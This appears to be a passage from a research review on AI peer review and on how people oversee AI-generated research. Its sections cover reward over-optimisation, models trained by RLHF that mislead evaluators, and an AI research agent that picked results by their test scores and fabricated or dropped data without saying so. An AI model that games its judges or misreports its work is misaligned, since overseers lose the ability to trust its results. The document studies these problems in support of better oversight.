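Other evidence suggests that published papers contain many unacknowledged errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. People then checked all 316 mistakes reported in a sample of 60 papers, each of which had at least one that GPT-5 had reported as potentially serious. They confirmed 263 (83.2%), an average of more than four per paper, though most were minor. If the papers in Son and colleagues' benchmark are similar, some of o3's apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

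### How much of the criticism is right

Many criticisms in real reviews are not about objective mistakes. For example, a reviewer may say that an experiment lacks a control, or that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether these criticisms are right.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the manuscripts as they were before peer review, along with any supplementary files and code.

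The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then judged whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Incorrect | Average significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
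|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 7.7% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 20.9% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Overall, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good on all three counts, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's. The other two models did about as well as the human. GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often as the human, but still scored higher because it raised more significant points. Its criticisms are therefore more useful to an overseer who can weed out the incorrect ones than to one who can't.

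The percentages may overstate the models' performance because each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test of the models, but it also encourages a reviewer to leave out trivial points. In total, the top-rated humans' criticisms received 544 ratings that were good on all three criteria, and GPT-5.2's received 259.

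Some incorrect criticisms were easy to refute. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. A scientist replied that the paper described the correction in lines 489 to 496. In 37 comments, the scientists said an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when it was in the paper.

Other criticisms were harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but a scientist in the field called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such details internally and journals do not expect them to be published. Ignoring a field's norms was the weakness the scientists mentioned most often, in 54 comments. An overseer from outside the field could check the complaint about air pollution by reading the paper, but would probably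 accept the one about particle physics.

### How much reviewers' criticisms overlap

Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers overlap in two ways, which give very different figures for the same reviews.

One measure of agreement between two reviewers is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer, in which both make the same complaint about the same part of the paper. This was 3.1% for two humans and 21.0% for two AI reviewers. The other measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that appear anywhere in the other's review, which was about 26% for two humans.

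Suppose two reviewers make eight criticisms each and have two in common. Of the 64 possible pairs of criticisms (8 × 8), two match, or 3.1%. But each reviewer has also made a quarter of the other's points, so the two human figures are compatible.

The pair-based measure also depends on how many criticisms each review makes. Two identical reviews would score 12.5% if they made eight criticisms each, but 25% if they made four. The AI reviewers averaged about four criticisms, so their score of 21.0% means that they mostly made the same points, assuming each criticism matches at most one in the other review. Two humans who made four criticisms each and had one in common would score 6.3%. After adjusting for length, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the humans, compared with seven times in the raw figures.

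The scientists considered most of the human criticisms correct. Much of the difference between human reviews therefore comes from reviewers noticing different things rather than making mistakes.

An AI reviewer made about 27% of a human reviewer's points, roughly the same as another human would. An editor who replaced one of several human reviewers with a model would lose little variety, but one who replaced all of them would lose more. Three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same complaint only 46% of the time.

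About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists considered 82% of these correct. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert rarely has time to do.

### Whether people can tell correct criticisms from false ones

The best test would be to show people a mix of criticisms that researchers already know to be correct or false, then count how many correct ones people accept and how many false ones they reject. None of these studies of AI reviewing did this for research papers.

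In a study by Bianchi and colleagues, people confirmed 263 of 316 reported mistakes that had survived peer review. This fits the claim that people can recognise flaws that others have missed. But there was no answer key, so some confirmations and rejections may have been wrong. The checkers had also helped to write the study, and they considered only objective mistakes.

The people and the AI checker agreed less about which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, at least one of them considered 100 potentially serious, but they agreed on only 62 of those.

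In Kim and colleagues' study, a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. However, they judged most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28.

If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11%. When one accepted a criticism, the other did too about 92% of the time, but when one rejected a criticism, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Even experts in the field therefore often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Some of these disagreements may have been about clarity, because the scientists also had to mark unclear criticisms as incorrect.

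An older study of computer code gives more direct evidence that people can remove false criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced programmers who reviewed the code themselves, though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task.

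For other reviews, the programmers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, and they often deleted some. Other programmers, who had a description of a known bug, then rated the reviews. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the programmers had removed some bad criticisms without losing many good ones. Their reviews still contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than reviews written without CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit for summaries, where AI help raised recall with almost no loss of precision.

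Raters also agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. Overseers would usually have to judge a criticism without such a description.

CriticGPT also examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the criticism decided 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated such answers without any criticism to read, they gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

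This suggests that people miss flaws that they accept once a model points them out. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these probably had more flaws than the others. There was also no answer key, so people may have believed some false criticisms.

### Studies of opinions and edits

Larger studies have measured how people respond to AI feedback, but not whether they respond correctly. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive feedback from an AI system. The system commented on the reviews rather than the papers. It suggested making vague criticisms more specific, pointed out passages in the paper that might already answer a reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks.

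Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the updated versions clearer and more informative.

This shows that the feedback changed what reviewers wrote, but not whether they followed the good suggestions and ignored the bad ones. A clear, specific criticism can still be false. The feedback about overlooked passages could have provided a better test, because someone could check whether each passage answered the reviewer's question.

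The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI review alongside the human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that the AI system caught 64% of planted errors in a separate test, while a model given a single instruction to review the paper caught 43%.

In 5,834 survey responses about the conference's reviews, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also considered the AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. These are opinions, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

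Among committee members who answered questions about an AI review, 47% thought it had raised concerns that a human would have had trouble finding. But only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The AI's points may have been too minor to matter, or reviewers may have wrongly dismissed some serious ones. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

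Authors should be good at checking criticisms of their own papers, since they know the work best. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors at two computer science conferences before the submission deadline. More than 90% of survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Many authors therefore seem to have found the feedback useful even though they rejected a good deal of it.

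Several authors described errors that were hard to find but easy to confirm. One wrote of "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and their new version needed seven or eight pages of changes and additions. In the tests on SPOT's errors, the tool found a counterexample to a claim that a paper's main theorem relied on. A mathematician could check it without repeating the search.

But authors also have a reason to dismiss criticism. Nguyen and colleagues put an AI reviewer online, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. According to an AI judge, 39% of the disliked comments were false alarms, but 22% were correct. Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of the judge's labels and thought some of the correct comments were minor. They did not report how many of the liked comments were false, and users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the votes give only a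 rough idea of how well people tell correct comments from false ones.

### What careful confirmation costs

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. They rated 908 of them twice, so the average time per rating was 7.3 minutes.

LeBlanc and colleagues found that a first review takes a median of four hours, and reviews in Kim and colleagues' sample typically contained nine criticisms. At that rate, producing each criticism would take about 27 minutes, roughly four times as long as confirming one. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of people.

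Confirming all the criticisms of a paper still takes a long time. The scientists spent an average of 4.3 hours on each paper they assessed, about as long as a typical first review, although they checked around 35 criticisms in that time. If each of GPT-5.5's comments in Litvak's test took 7.3 minutes to check, a person would need more than six hours to get through the comments on one paper, which the model produced for about 30 cents.

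Checking takes even more time per real flaw when few of the reports are correct. Suppose someone takes 7.3 minutes to check each of the ten passages that GPT-5 listed for a paper in Xi and colleagues' test. They would spend 73 minutes on each paper, and only 39% of the lists would include the planted error. They would need about three hours for every planted error they found, even if they recognised each one.

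### Leaving the sorting to a model

A model could remove weak criticisms before a person sees them. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EquiReview-R, a system built to do this. For each criticism in a draft review, it collects the strongest evidence for and against, works out what would settle the question, and decides whether to keep, narrow or remove the criticism. It then looks for serious flaws that the draft missed.

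Zhang and colleagues tested EquiReview-R on 271 papers. In 15.5% of the draft reviews, at least one serious criticism should have been removed or narrowed. EquiReview-R reduced this to 8.1%. It also left serious flaws unreported or unresolved in slightly fewer papers, 12.5% compared with 14.4%. When the system that wrote the drafts instead used the same amount of computation to look for more flaws, 17.3% of its reviews had a serious criticism that should have been removed or narrowed.

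AI models decided which criticisms were justified, so these results show only that other models found EquiReview-R's reviews more acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also tested the systems on papers with an inserted flaw and on clean versions. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the inserted flaws and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean versions. Given the same amount of computation, the system that wrote the drafts found 96.7% of the flaws but raised false concerns about 10.8% of the clean versions. This is better evidence that a model can remove false criticisms while keeping nearly all the correct ones, at least for inserted flaws.

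Kim and colleagues tried to automate their own ratings, with less encouraging results. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists accepted about 89% of these criticisms, so a judge that accepted every one would have done about as well.

Kim and colleagues also used AI judges in a benchmark for reviewers. The AI judges rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 60.0% when the scientists judged. The reviews may not have been identical, but the model's criticisms are unlikely to have improved that much, so AI judges seem to be too generous, at least to this model.

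Filtering can also remove real flaws. The AAAI system examined each paper in stages before combining the results into one review. The stage that assessed significance caught 53% of the planted errors about significance, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

A filter cannot add a flaw that nobody has reported, so EquiReview-R searches again before it marks a review as complete. It marked 142 of the 271 reviews as complete, but further checks found that eight of those (5.6%) had missed a serious flaw or left one unresolved. The true figure could be higher, because those checks also relied on AI models. If every model overlooks the same omission, as happened seven times in Litvak's test, a person will have no criticism to confirm.

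## What changes when work is selected or trained to pass review

Human authors write to please reviewers, but they usually submit one version of a paper. An AI developer can generate a hundred versions and keep the one a judge rates highest, or train the model that writes them on the judge's verdicts. Both methods favour papers the judge rates highly, including those whose flaws it misses, so it may find a smaller share of the flaws in these papers than in ordinary ones.

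### How much a noisy judge helps

Choosing among several attempts improves quality even when the judge is unreliable. Suppose quality and the judge's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of *r*. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* candidates then raises average quality, measured in standard deviations, by

gain = *r* × *E*(*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is about 2.5.

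*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves this by splitting each candidate's quality into *r* times its score and a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing by score favours neither high nor low remainders, so they average zero among the winners, and the winners' average quality is *r* times their average score.

At ICLR 2027, two reviewers' first impressions of a paper had an estimated correlation of 0.19. If each impression is the paper's quality plus independent noise, this correlation equals *r*², so *r* is √0.19, or about 0.44, for one reviewer. For the average of three reviewers, *r* is √(3 × 0.19 / (1 + 2 × 0.19)), or about 0.64. The table shows the resulting gains in standard deviations.

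| Candidates | One reviewer | Average of three | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

With 100 candidates, one reviewer's choice would on average be as good as a paper at the 86th percentile, and three reviewers' choice as good as one at the 95th. Because reviewers' judgments are noisy, three reviewers would need just over 70 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from ten, and a single reviewer would need almost 3,000.

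These gains are probably too high for papers by a single AI system, which may resemble each other more than ICLR submissions do and so be harder for reviewers to tell apart. The formula can also be far off when scores and quality are not normally distributed. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, a checker whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality achieved 32% of a perfect checker's result with 4,096 candidates. In another, AI judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates.

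### Flaws that selection makes more common

Arbuzov and colleagues, who estimated the 0.19 figure, count only what a paper's reviewers agree on as quality, so the calculated gains don't show whether selection reduces flaws that every reviewer misses. Selection leaves such a flaw as common as before if it has no effect on scores, and makes it more common if it makes papers look better.

Suppose an AI system never tries to deceive anyone, but 5% of its papers test a method on the data used to train it, and nobody can tell which ones by reading them. The mistake inflates the results and raises a paper's score by one standard deviation. If a judge picks the best of ten papers, the winner has this flaw about 15% of the time. With 100 papers, the winner has it about a third of the time, and with 10,000, about two-thirds.

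*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a related problem in two AI systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. Each system runs several versions of a project and chooses which to pursue or report. It should choose without looking at the final test results, because a version chosen for those results may have scored well by chance.

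The researchers gave two systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, sets of five versions to choose from. When the version that did best in development also had the best test results, The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82% of the time and never chose the worst one. The researchers then reversed the test results, so that the version that had done worst in development did best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 now chose that version 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Someone who reads only the final paper would not see the rejected versions.

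### Why training can go further than selection

Selection is limited to what a model already produces. If one output in a million would fool the judge, a batch of 100 has a 0.01% chance of containing one. Training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that win approval, and the next round starts from the changed model. Over many rounds, a rare way of fooling the judge can become common.

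*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a judge's approval becomes the target. The judges were reward models, which score outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, one large reward model stood in for true quality. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then used these as judges, both to select outputs and to train a model. As they optimised harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

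For selection, the change in true quality fitted the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the judge's mistakes cancel the improvement. Quality peaks when *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

With selection, *d* grows very slowly, from about 1.9 for the best of 100 outputs to 3.2 for the best of 60,000. In training, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so training for longer can take a model well past the peak.

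When the judge scored them equally, training and selection produced fairly similar true quality, and true quality peaked higher with training. The greater danger of training comes from continuing it too long.

Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because the judges were wrong about unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data a judge learned from, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. A reviewer who takes a long statistics section as a sign of care could make the same mistake. Random noise in the judge's scores does not explain the fall, because noise makes *r* smaller in the selection formula, but the gain still increases with every extra candidate.

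Reddy and Karmakar found a similar fall when they trained a model against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score rose, while the reward from running the trained model's programs fell by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with a 10% stream of real results, the reward from running the programs was six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating a judge with real results therefore helps it stay accurate, but this requires some way to find out which outputs work.

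Collecting more of the same judgements helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the selection experiment with up to 8,192 candidates and a much larger model as a stand-in for true quality. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only about 40%. The researchers conclude that developers should limit optimisation according to how much data the judge was trained on, though they did not test this with human judges or by training a model.

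*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models for human-style approval made evaluators with limited time accept more wrong answers, but barely made the models more accurate.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research. One is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a paper has ten errors and a reviewer notices three. If training eliminates those three kinds of error, the next paper has seven errors and is better than the first, but the reviewer finds none of them. Recall measured on ordinary papers would then greatly overestimate the share of errors the reviewer can catch in papers produced after such training.

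AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. Such mistakes may be easy to fix once someone notices them, and overseers could add them to a checklist.

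A third reason is that AI systems' errors may be more alike, because copies of one model share their training. There is some evidence that even different models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 is only as good as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is as good as averaging about 2.1.

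Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Shared errors weaken panels of AI judges too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. In data analysed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two AI overseers may agree only because they share an error.

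The fourth reason is volume. The review of agent swarms cites early measurements that link generative AI use to a 36–60% increase in preprints (papers shared before peer review). Human reviewing already takes a lot of time. By early November 2026, the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had taken about 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. Overseers with more papers to check will have less time for each one. They could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

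Finally, some AI research may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow. This could be the most serious problem, because giving reviewers more time might not help.

Bowkis and colleagues mostly predict future difficulties rather than directly compare AI and human errors. They accept that many of today's AI errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is most convincing for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

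### What an overseer can do that a journal reviewer cannot

A journal reviewer usually has a manuscript and a few unpaid hours. Someone overseeing AI research can spend days on an important result, rerun experiments and read the code. They can also keep a log of everything the AI system did. That log would be like the hospital's admission records in the invented drug trial, which reveal a flaw that readers can't see in the paper.

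Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help. They gave an AI auditor research projects by the two AI systems and asked whether each had a specific problem, such as training on test data or choosing a version by its test results. Half of the projects in each test had the problem. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs.

| | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs |
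|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it saw only the paper. Seeing the records helped a great deal, but the auditor still raised many false alarms. If only one project in ten had the problem, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The researchers planted some of the flaws and told the auditor what to look for, so an overseer might do worse with flaws that arise naturally.

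Records can reveal things that a paper leaves out. In several runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it was given or made up its own, and the final papers sometimes did not mention this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer found a problem in a paper's raw code, which one scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened. The scientist wrote that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were "basically" wrong. Another scientist said a criticism seemed right but could not be certain without reading all the code. An overseer with access to the records can therefore confirm a flaw, but still has to read through them to do so.

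Rerunning an experiment can expose an invented or lucky result, but it would not reveal that a program trains on its test data, because the program would make the same mistake each time. Giving reviewers more time should help them catch flaws they miss through haste, but it should help less with flaws they miss because they share a mistaken theory.

Machine-checked proofs don't depend on winning a judge's approval, since persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker. But they only cover claims that someone can state formally. Reddy and Karmakar give "this drug target is promising" as an example of a claim nobody yet knows how to formalise.

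An overseer can also reject work and demand new attempts until one passes. This helps only up to a limit, which depends on how often the overseer accepts bad work. Suppose one attempt in five is sound, and the overseer accepts 90% of sound attempts and 30% of unsound ones. Of 100 attempts, the overseer would accept 18 sound and 24 unsound, so only 43% of the accepted work would be sound.

Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a sound result after at most *N* independent attempts:

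*S* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is both sound and accepted (0.18), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.42). One attempt gives an 18% chance of a sound result, three give 34%, and more attempts can never raise the chance above 43%. If access to code and logs let the overseer reduce wrong acceptances from 30% to 3%, the limit would rise to 88%. The formula holds only if the AI system does not learn from the rejections. If it does, demanding more attempts becomes a form of training against the overseer, and wrong acceptances may become more common.
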